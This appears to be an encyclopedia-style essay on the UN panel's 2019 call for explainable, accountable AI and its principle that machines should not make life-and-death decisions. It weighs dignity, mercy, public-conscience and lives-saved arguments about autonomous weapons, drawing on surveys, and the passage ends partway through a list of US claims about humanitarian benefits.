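# Explainability, human accountability and the rule that machines should not make life-and-death decisions

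## What the UN panel recommended in 2019

The non-delegation principle is the claim that people should not let machines decide to take a human life. It is part of a wider debate about which decisions people may hand to software, and what they must keep when they do: the chance to approve or stop an action, some understanding of why the machine acted, and liability for the outcome. The debate is sharpest over autonomous weapon systems, which UN documents usually call lethal autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Similar questions arise about hospital software and driverless cars.

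In June 2019 a United Nations panel combined the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions with calls for explainable systems, accountable humans and regular audits. Its recommendation is not binding. In four sentences, it includes several proposed methods for keeping humans in charge of autonomous systems but defines none of them.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 to propose how governments, companies, researchers and civil society could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba chaired it. The 20 members, including the American internet pioneer Vint Cerf, served in a personal capacity, so their views did not commit any government or employer.

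The panel's report, "The Age of Digital Interdependence", contained eleven recommendations in five groups. Most dealt with internet access, digital skills, human rights online and the UN's own structures. One, numbered 3C, dealt with artificial intelligence and was in the group on human rights and human agency. It attracted little notice at first. UN News' *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report* covered the launch and the proposals on connectivity, women's inclusion and social media companies, but did not mention 3C.

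### Recommendation 3C, clause by clause

Guterres reproduced the recommendation in a footnote to the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). The panel began by recommending that developers design autonomous intelligent systems so that the systems' decisions can be explained and humans can be held accountable for their use. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in a form that its users, reviewers or subjects can understand. Accountability is the duty of identified people or bodies to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. The panel called for accountability for the use of a system, which suggests that the organization running it, such as a hospital or army, must answer for it. The panel did not say whether the company that built the system must answer as well.

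Under Recommendation 3C, audits and certification schemes should monitor whether AI systems comply with "engineering and ethical standards". An audit checks a system, or the records about it, against a standard, and a certificate is a formal statement that the system meets one. Both therefore depend on standards that the panel treated as work still to do. It wanted governments to develop them together with companies, experts and civil society.

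The next sentence, "Life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines", drew the most attention afterwards. It is the only outright prohibition in the recommendation, and it has no exceptions. The passive wording leaves open who must refrain, which could be a soldier, a commander, a defence ministry or a manufacturer. The recommendation ends by calling for more cooperation on how to apply principles such as transparency and non-bias in different social settings.

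The panel gave its reasons in chapter 3.1 of the report. Legal systems assume that decisions can be traced to people, so a court that wants to punish a wrong or compensate a victim looks for someone who chose to act or failed to take care. When an autonomous system comes between the order and the harm, everyone involved can blame the system, and the panel feared that people would use such systems to evade responsibility. Philosophers call the harder case, in which no human can fairly be blamed, a responsibility gap. The panel added that people affected by a decision should be able to appeal against it.

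This reasoning supports explanation, accountability and audits well, but it supports the ban on delegation less directly. Suppose a state names in advance an officer who will stand trial for any unlawful death an autonomous weapon causes, and the weapon keeps full records. Every decision can then be traced to a person who is held responsible, but the machine still chooses whom to kill. Anyone who objects to that arrangement needs a further reason. The right of appeal also suits a refused loan better than a missile strike, after which relatives may win redress but nobody can reverse the decision.

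For the prohibition itself, the panel endorsed Guterres's call for a ban. He had made it in Lisbon in November 2018, in a speech the United Nations published as *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*. Guterres accepted that machines do many things better than people, such as medical diagnosis, but he objected to weapons that select and destroy targets by themselves. He argued that they would make it harder to avoid escalation and to guarantee respect for the laws of war and human rights on the battlefield. Better engineering might address these predicted problems, but his objection that such weapons are "morally repugnant" does not depend on how well they perform.

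Exactly what the ban would cover has changed over the years. In Lisbon, Guterres spoke of machines with the power and discretion to take human lives. In his March 2019 message to government experts in Geneva, which the UN issued as *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*, he added the words "without human involvement", and the panel followed that wording closely. UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025) reported that by May 2025 he was asking states to prohibit machines that take lives "without human control".

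The change matters because a commander who launches a weapon and lets it search for targets is involved, but may control very little of what follows. Under the 2019 wording, the ban would cover few weapons, if any. UN News' *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN chief* reports that Guterres said that year that no country or armed force favoured "fully autonomous" weapons of this kind. In the same message, he welcomed the Geneva experts' 2018 statement that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

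### One drone, three settings

Much of the disagreement is about what a person does between switching a weapon on and the moment it fires. For example, a drone might have a camera, a missile and software that recognises military vehicles. Its crew could set it to fire only with their approval, to fire unless they stop it, or to fire without their involvement.

When the drone is set to ask for approval, it finds a truck, matches it to a target profile, shows the image to an operator and waits. This setup has a human in the loop, which means the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. The software is a decision-support system because it recommends a target or a decision, which a human then approves or rejects. Such software can also be a program at headquarters that turns surveillance data into a list of proposed targets. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military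 domain*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office, includes decision support among the military uses of AI. Hospitals and welfare offices use the same arrangement when an employee signs a program's recommendation.

The drone can instead be set to show the operator the same image with a countdown and to fire when the countdown ends unless the operator intervenes. This is a human on the loop. The operator's silence now allows the strike instead of preventing it, so an operator who is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming in practice lets it go ahead.

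When the drone is set to act alone, it flies to an area, searches it and fires without reporting back first, so the human is out of the loop. But people still chose the area, the hours of operation and the kinds of vehicle to attack, and they decided to launch it.

The drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system when it acts alone or when it acts unless a human stops it, because in both cases no human identifies, selects or engages the target. It does not meet the definition when it needs a human's approval before acting. The airframe, missile and recognition software may be identical in all three cases, and the difference may be one line in a configuration file. A rule about autonomous weapons is therefore largely a rule about how people use them, which an inspector cannot check by looking at the hardware.

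The drone example also shows how explainability differs from traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and how it reached an output. If the truck turns out to have been an ambulance, investigators with good records can recover the images, the software version, the setting and the name of the person who chose it. They may still be unable to say why the software mistook an ambulance for a military truck, in which case the strike is traceable but poorly explained. Accountability is also separate, since even a complete record of the strike has no consequences for anyone unless a court, commander or ministry acts on it.

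### What the panel left undefined

The panel did not specify what it meant by "life-and-death decisions". The phrase could cover a missile that picks its target, but arguably also a triage tool that ranks patients for the last intensive-care bed, or a car that brakes, or fails to brake, for a pedestrian. Read literally, the panel's sentence would forbid automatic emergency braking, which exists because drivers react too slowly. It is hard to believe that the panel intended this. Limiting the phrase to decisions to kill on purpose would exclude the car and the triage tool, though the tool may determine who dies as surely as a weapon does. A definition that included every choice that foreseeably affects who survives would cover much of medicine and road safety.

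The panel also did not say when a person has delegated a decision. A commander who sets the drone to act alone, but confines it to a stretch of empty desert for ten minutes and to tanks as targets, has arguably made the decision that matters and left the machine to carry it out. With the drone set to ask, a human formally decides every strike, but an operator who approves a long series of recommendations at a few seconds each may be deciding very little. What the prohibition covers depends heavily on whether delegation is defined by who triggers the strike or by who judges whether to strike.

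The panel also did not say who should receive an explanation. The drone's operator needs reasons within seconds, before the strike, and in a form that makes a mistake visible. An investigator has weeks, and wants to know whether the error lay in the sensor, the training data or the orders. An engineer may be satisfied with a technical account that would mean nothing to a court. The family in the ambulance would want to know why this happened to them and who will answer for it. The panel's remark about appeals suggests that it had the affected person in mind, at least in part, but 3C does not specify a recipient.

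### Three duties in the law of war

Guterres's worry about the battlefield concerns international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its duties, set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, come up in nearly every argument about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires those who fight to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. The drone would therefore need to identify what the people in a truck are doing, as well as recognize the truck.

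Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The attack is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of civilians it actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful.

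Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to make the other two duties effective. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective advance warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last requirement is the hardest to meet with a drone that acts alone, because the situation may change after a human last looks at it.

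### What the UN kept

The 2020 road map was Guterres's formal response to the panel. He reported that the AI recommendation had drawn hundreds of responses, and singled out the sentence on life-and-death decisions, which he said matched his own call for a ban. His only example of a machine that might make such decisions was the autonomous weapon, so the road map did not take up broader readings of the phrase. Explainability and audits appear only in the footnote that reproduces recommendation 3C. Guterres also counted more than 160 sets of AI principles around the world with no common platform, and announced an advisory body that might, among other things, exchange views on standards and compliance. He left the weapons question to the states already discussing it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

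Explainability appeared again in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution includes "explainable" among the qualities of a trustworthy system, but for its own purposes limits that term to systems "in the non-military domain". ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, criticised that limit in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. It argued that demands for safe and trustworthy AI should apply to military uses at least as much as to civilian ones, and that no standard exists for telling the two apart when a system can serve both. The drone's recognition software is one such system, since much the same program might count lorries at a border crossing.

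In September 2024 governments agreed the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which calls for an accountable and transparent approach to new technologies with "effective human oversight". Its section on AI, available as ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits them to promoting transparency, accountability and robust oversight in line with international law. Transparency is a looser demand than explainability, because a public body can disclose that it uses an algorithm, and even how it tested the algorithm, without being able to say why it refused a particular applicant.

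The advisory body that Guterres had promised in 2020 formed in October 2023 and published its conclusions in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It found that accountability was already often absent, as the 2019 panel had feared, including where organisations deploy systems that nobody can explain. It also warned that fewer and fewer individuals might answer for harms that follow from their decisions to automate.

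3C had called for standards, and the United Nations body counted 3 AI standards adopted by the main international standards organisations by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. Basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency still had no agreed definitions. International enforcement had progressed less. The body had received feedback that monitoring and verification would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for building such institutions around AI as a technology.

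The advisory body was more specific about weapons than the panel, which had written of life-and-death decisions. It wrote that nobody should automate "kill decisions" through AI, and it wanted a clear red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. That wording covers a drone that acts unless stopped as well as one that acts alone. The advisory body also urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026, a goal that Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had already set, and reported that 120 member states supported one. It based its position on "legal and moral grounds" and named several of the legal principles at risk, including distinction and proportionality, but did not explain the moral grounds.

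## The moral case against letting machines decide to kill

The advisory body did not explain its "moral grounds", but philosophers and lawyers had been debating such grounds for more than a decade. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes how the International Committee of the Red Cross divides objections to autonomous weapons into two kinds. Some concern the technology's limits, such as its trouble telling fighters from civilians, and would no longer apply if engineers overcame those limits, while others would hold however good the machines became.

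An objection to autonomous weapons can support a permanent rule only if better engineering would not resolve it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins test for this by asking whether the objection would still count against using the weapons even if those weapons would win a just war with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. Philosophers call an objection that passes this test deontological, because it limits what people may do even to achieve the best result.

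Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments in his 2013 UN report whether it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they could obey the law of war and would save lives on average. If so, no level of technical skill could justify them. The rules on distinction and proportionality mainly protect civilians, but Heyns's question also covered enemy soldiers, whom the law allows their opponents to kill. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said when he presented the report, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

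### Dignity

The most common answer to Heyns's question appeals to human dignity. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who deliberately kills a person must first recognise the victim as a human being and weigh whether to take that life.
2. A machine cannot do this. It matches sensor readings to a target profile, and the person is only a data point.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its own target, no human does the weighing either.
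4. Killing with an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim is a lawful target and dies no more painfully than a soldier's bullet would have allowed.

Heyns argued that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and accept responsibility for each life lost. Delegating that decision to a machine removes the moment of deliberation. He wrote that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have no morality and cannot die. He also took seriously the common reaction that autonomous weapons are a kind of mechanised pesticide that treats people like vermin.

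Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, derived a similar duty from law. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that the human rights to life and due process forbid giving a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use legitimate. He drew on the model of a courtroom and understood due process as the right to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to human understanding. On this view, a program that issued verdicts would abolish that right however few mistakes it made. Asaro treated whether machines ought to make decisions about killing as a moral question, separate from the empirical question of whether they could make them acceptably.

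*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) traced the idea to an essay on war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to other people must be directed at them as persons, who could recognise themselves as its object. Soldiers can meet this demand even while killing, because a soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. If only a machine makes that check, the relationship between attacker and target seems to be missing.

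Sparrow himself raised the most serious problem for this view. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody can know who that will be when it is laid. If the missile officer can still respect the people he kills, then so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, because the human has already made the decision that the machine carries out. Skerker and colleagues add that a machine without moral agency is only a tool, so the relationship is between the officer and the target, as it is with a missile. A machine with full moral agency could itself recognise the target as a person.

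How well this comparison works depends on the mission. The missile officer has chosen a place and a moment, and can find out beforehand what is there. A commander who confines a drone to a patch of desert for ten minutes can do the same. This is not possible for a commander who sends a drone to roam a province for a week, because there may be no particular attack to weigh at launch. The closest precedent for the roaming weapon is the mine. Most states have renounced anti-personnel mines, mainly because they harm civilians long after a war, but Heyns counted the objection to giving machines power over human life among the reasons.

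Sparrow's own reply is that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. He took public hostility to killer robots as evidence that people already see death by robot as degrading. On this account, the officer who launches an autonomous weapon does have a relationship with its victims, but a disrespectful one. Sparrow admitted that this case is much weaker than critics of the weapons might prefer, though he thought it strong enough to justify a treaty. Conventions can also change, so his objection would fade if people grew used to autonomous weapons, as they did to long-range artillery.

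Skerker and colleagues found the comparison with other forbidden weapons unconvincing, because poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit and an autonomous weapon need not be. They proposed a different basis for the same intuition. They argued that people who join the armed forces give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can reason morally and understand the value of a life. A soldier cannot pass this permission to kill on to a machine, because a machine cannot carry the duties that come with it. Sending the machine anyway breaks what they call the martial contract between combatants.

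This argument would distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery, since the gunner himself exercises the permission to kill. It also depends on the disputed doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other. The model is built around volunteers, though many soldiers are conscripts. The three philosophers wanted to explain why so many people find the weapons grotesque, and did not expect to persuade people who reject the doctrine.

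Other critics doubt that dignity is the right concept. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that a violation of dignity lies in how someone treats the victim, and that it makes no difference to a person under a bomb whether a pilot or a program released it. After reviewing the claims and criticisms in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey accepted that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses of the word. But she noted that other weapons and technologies can too, and advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that a successful argument would have to identify a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Supporters of a ban have not agreed on such a property.

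*Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both the people who kill and the people they kill, because routine and authorisation from above already weaken soldiers' moral restraint, and automation strengthens both effects. This avoids Birnbacher's objection, since the harm no longer depends on what the victim experiences. But the argument then rests on a prediction about how armies will behave, which evidence could refute. The argument also applies to decision-support systems if their operators approve targets by routine.

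### Killing for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument in 2015. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper that disputes their argument, states its core claim, that even a machine whose moral decisions were as good as a human's could not make them for the right reasons. They reason that whoever decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all, because that takes beliefs, desires and probably consciousness. They conclude that armies should not let machines decide to kill.

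The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which has a long history. Christian writers on just war, from Augustine onwards, cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. The three philosophers support the premise with examples. One is a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but who obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Another is a sociopath who follows the same rules without any sense of why killing matters. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, and more uneasy still if a government made it a policy to recruit such men. A machine resembles the sociopath because it can follow the rules but cannot understand their purpose.

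But a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot kill from bad motives. Purves and Jenkins, writing with Skerker, accepted that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further. It holds that although real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, a weapon incapable of bad motives is morally preferable to troops who may have them. On motives alone, human troops would be the better choice only if they were ideal soldiers.

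The example of the sociopath is a partial reply, because he has no hatred and still troubles us. But some of that unease may come from expecting him to break the rules one day, and the argument assumes a machine that would not. The human who launches the weapon also has reasons, which may be good ones. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser described a serious reason against using autonomous weapons, but one that large enough benefits could outweigh, such as far fewer mistakes than soldiers make. The argument would therefore raise the standard that an autonomous weapon must meet, but it would not support the panel's rule that machines should never make life-and-death decisions.

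Some philosophers who reject simple counting of lives do not oppose the weapons. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defended the weapons' use within just war theory, which does not let a government trade one person's rights against a larger total of lives saved. They thought the important moral question was whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and that some weapons could.

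### Mercy

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had in his sights an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, although the law of war allowed him to.

The argument from mercy generalises from cases like this. Human soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to kill, and it is good that they do. A machine that follows rules will attack whenever its rules permit, so replacing soldiers with such machines would remove mercy from war. Heyns worried about judging machines by the minimum standard that the law sets for people. Soldiers can fall below that minimum, but they can also rise above it and show what he called "grace and compassion". He thought that an army of machines that only ever met that minimum might mean giving up hope for a better world.

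His report also contains much of the case against this argument. Robots would not normally act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. They do not rape, and they would not torture civilians unless programmed to. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once to save himself, but a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. An army could also program its weapons to be more restrained than the law requires, for instance by never attacking anyone running away. Over a whole war, such a rule might spare more people than the occasional kindness of individual soldiers.

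Rules of this kind cover only the situations that someone anticipated, and no programmer would have listed a man holding up his trousers. Orwell himself did not expect this to matter until he saw it. Replacing soldiers with machines would mean a real loss of mercy, but the size of that loss depends on how often soldiers show it, and Heyns gave no estimate. The argument therefore depends more on how soldiers and machines perform than it first appears to. Soldiers' mercy must be weighed against their cruelty, and the balance could favour the machines. Since the law does not entitle an enemy soldier to mercy, it is also hard to say that a weapon wrongs him by failing to show any.

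### The public conscience

Opponents of autonomous weapons use the Martens clause to turn a moral objection into a legal one. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and its modern version is in Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents argue that this forbids weapons that offend the public conscience, and that most people find killing by machine abhorrent. They conclude that the law already forbids it, or at least that states should say so in a treaty.

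Heyns read the clause as a ban on weapons that run counter to public conscience. Many lawyers read it more narrowly, as stopping a state from claiming that it may do whatever no treaty prohibits, but not as outlawing any weapon by itself. Existing rules such as distinction and precautions also apply to autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether these weapons fall into a gap in the law. Even on the narrow reading, widespread condemnation would be a good reason for governments to write a ban. Surveys can test whether that condemnation exists.

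In December 2018, the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one per cent opposed their use and 22 per cent supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Ipsos found a similar level of opposition in 28 countries two years later.

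The question did not mention anything the weapons might achieve. In a 2016 survey experiment by Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when he told them that doing so would protect US troops. They also became more willing to develop them when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. At least some of the opposition therefore came from weighing the weapons' harms against their benefits.

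The most detailed recent evidence comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). One was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), how far they agreed that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The table gives the average answers, and the midpoint of each scale is 4.

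| Country | Autonomous defence system is appropriate | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 | 5.52 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 | 5.65 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 | 5.43 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 | 5.15 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 | 5.39 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 | 5.73 |
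| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 | 5.71 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 | 5.36 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country. In Britain, AI that identifies targets for future air strikes scored 4.67 and AI that suggests attack options during combat scored 4.45, while the system that acts alone scored 3.89. People care whether a human stays involved, but the autonomous system's average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. In Spain, people called lethal autonomous weapons morally unacceptable but rated an example of one as fairly appropriate.

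The survey's wording explains some of this. Its example was a defence system that destroys "enemy units", so respondents may have pictured vehicles or incoming drones more than people. Jungherr and colleagues expected an offensive weapon to meet stronger opposition. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and all three statements about lethal autonomy were against it. Many respondents had no opinion on the system. In France, only 674 of 1,000 rated it, while 904 answered the question about life-and-death decisions. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

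Even so, moral principle had a limited influence on how people judged the weapon. Those who objected to lethal autonomy on principle rated the autonomous system lower, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted the ratings about four times as strongly. Across all six military uses combined, principled opposition barely predicted the ratings. This is a problem for the strong reading of the Martens clause, and also for Sparrow, who relied on public hostility to show that the weapons express disrespect. As far as surveys can measure the public conscience, people support human control over killing as a general rule but do not clearly condemn every weapon that breaks it.

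Campaigners also treat the statements of moral leaders as evidence of the public conscience. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticised political and military leaders who evade responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles that protect civilisation. His criticism combines the principle that machines should not make such decisions with the 2019 panel's fear that people would use machines to avoid responsibility. Such statements matter to governments and believers, but they cannot show how many people share the view or what those people would give up for it.

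### Police and hospitals

If these arguments are sound, some of them apply well beyond war. Asaro extended the duty he argued for to policing, crowd control, border control and guarding prisoners. He thought similar arguments might cover automated decisions to detain, deport or evict people, or to deny them healthcare.

The dignity argument is stronger against a police robot than against a military one. An army may attack enemy soldiers because of the side they belong to, but police may normally kill only to stop a particular person from threatening life, so somebody has to judge that person's conduct. Defenders of police robots also cannot rely on comparisons with artillery and mines, because police forces have no accepted practice of killing people they have not identified. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver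 force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Mercy also matters, since police officers often have discretion to let someone go. The Martens clause does not apply, because it belongs to the law of armed conflict.

Medicine is harder to classify. Heyns pointed out that surgical robots already affect who lives and dies, but they do not decide to kill anyone. The same is true of a program that ranks patients for the last intensive-care bed. The objection does not apply to this program if autonomous killing is wrong because it involves an intention to kill without recognising the victim as a person. But if it is wrong because nobody weighs the individual's life, the patient ranked last has much the same complaint as the soldier. Mercy gives little guidance, because giving the bed to one patient means denying it to another.

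The argument from moral reasons applies most directly to the hospital, since choosing between patients is a moral decision and the program cannot make it for moral reasons. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted that benefits could outweigh their objection, so a hospital could accept the program if it saved enough additional lives. Asaro's principle is stricter. If it covers the denial of healthcare, a doctor would have to make the final decision, however many more patients the program alone would save.

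## The case that machines could save lives

The best-known defence of autonomous weapons is that armies should judge them by their results, as a hospital does when it adopts a ranking program because it saves more patients. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. He did not expect the robots to be perfect, but they would only have to do better than soldiers who are frightened, angry and exhausted.

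### Arkin's argument and the Iraq survey

Arkin's first reason, which Heyns also noted, is that a robot can hold its fire because it need not protect itself, and if it waits too long its army loses only equipment. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), called this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. Engineers can also build a robot without the fear, anger and desire for revenge that he blames for many war crimes. Its sensors may see through smoke or walls, and its software can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can.

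He also hoped that robots would avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing. Finally, robots working alongside soldiers could record abuses by either side, and this might deter some abuses.

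Arkin took his evidence about soldiers from an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines that the US Army carried out in Iraq in 2006. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and more than a third of both groups would have allowed torture in some circumstances. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people, which fits Arkin's view that emotion causes much of the misconduct.

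The survey is weaker evidence for robots than it first appears. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains that "mistreating" meant stealing from non-combatants, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. The survey therefore doesn't give the rate of wrongful attacks with weapons, which a robot would have to beat. Someone who does not agree that he would report a killing may also be undecided, so his answer doesn't show that he would keep quiet. *Warfare* (2026), a short overview of the debate, overlooks this possibility when it describes the same troops as people who would not report.

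Armies can also reduce misconduct without robots. In 2007 and 2008 the US Army tested ethics training in an infantry brigade in Iraq, using film clips and discussions led by the soldiers' own leaders. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of a random sample reported damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily. Three months after it, 5.0 per cent of a second sample did. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes in the brigade may explain some of the fall. But the result suggests that anyone assessing a future robot should compare it with a well-trained soldier.

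Remotely piloted drones are a more serious problem for the argument. A drone's operator may be thousands of kilometres from the fighting, and can safely wait as long as a robot can. Better sensors would help that operator too, and a robot that records abuses need not be armed. Most of the advantages on Arkin's list therefore come from keeping people out of danger or giving them better information, and an army could have these while a human still approved each attack. Removing the human from the decision would add only speed and freedom from human emotion and bias. Arkin's partial answer is that drone crews have also caused unlawful or mistaken deaths, and that killing from a distance can numb people to what they are doing.

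By 2013, Arkin's laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He listed as unsolved the problems of telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they have surrendered or are badly wounded. He wanted armies to use such robots only in narrow situations and alongside soldiers. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards but thought an outright ban premature. He argued that if robots came to comply with the law better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

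### Jamming, speed and rivals

Armies also have military reasons for autonomy, which would apply even if robots behaved no better than soldiers. In Ukraine the most pressing reason is the loss of radio contact. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of Business Insider's reporting, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said operators often lose the signal before impact, because Russian forces jam it or a steep dive breaks the drone's satellite link. On many drones the operator now marks a target on the screen, and the software continues the attack if the link fails.

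Both sides also get around jamming without autonomy by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. However, War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reported that countermeasures to these drones were already in development. Jamming is a better reason to let software finish an attack than to let it choose the target, because an operator who marked a tank before losing contact has already chosen the target.

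The argument from speed is strongest in missile defence. A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a ship and travels at twice the speed of sound arrives in about 30 seconds, and the crew may face several at once. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can therefore detect, track and fire at targets by itself. *Warfare* puts Israel's Iron Dome in the same category, because people cannot monitor and react as quickly as these systems do. The panel's rule hardly affects such a weapon as long as it shoots at missiles and shells, which have nobody on board. But air defences can misidentify aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

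Governments also fear that their opponents will go ahead with autonomous weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the passage concerns a possible future.

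Militaries reasonably fear that weapons that wait for human approval could lose to weapons that respond within a second. Each side therefore has a reason to automate, even if both would prefer that neither did. That is also a reason for them to agree not to, though inspectors would struggle to verify an agreement that depended on a software setting.

### The claim that existing law is enough

The United States and Russia have both used the prospect of fewer civilian deaths to argue against new prohibitions. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The following April, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) listed five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

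- Mines and shells could disable themselves when they no longer served a purpose.
- Software could search surveillance video for civilians whom commanders had missed.
- Planners could predict the effects of an attack more accurately.
- Weapons could identify, track and engage targets more precisely.
- Robots and automatic defences could give troops under fire more time before they had to shoot back.

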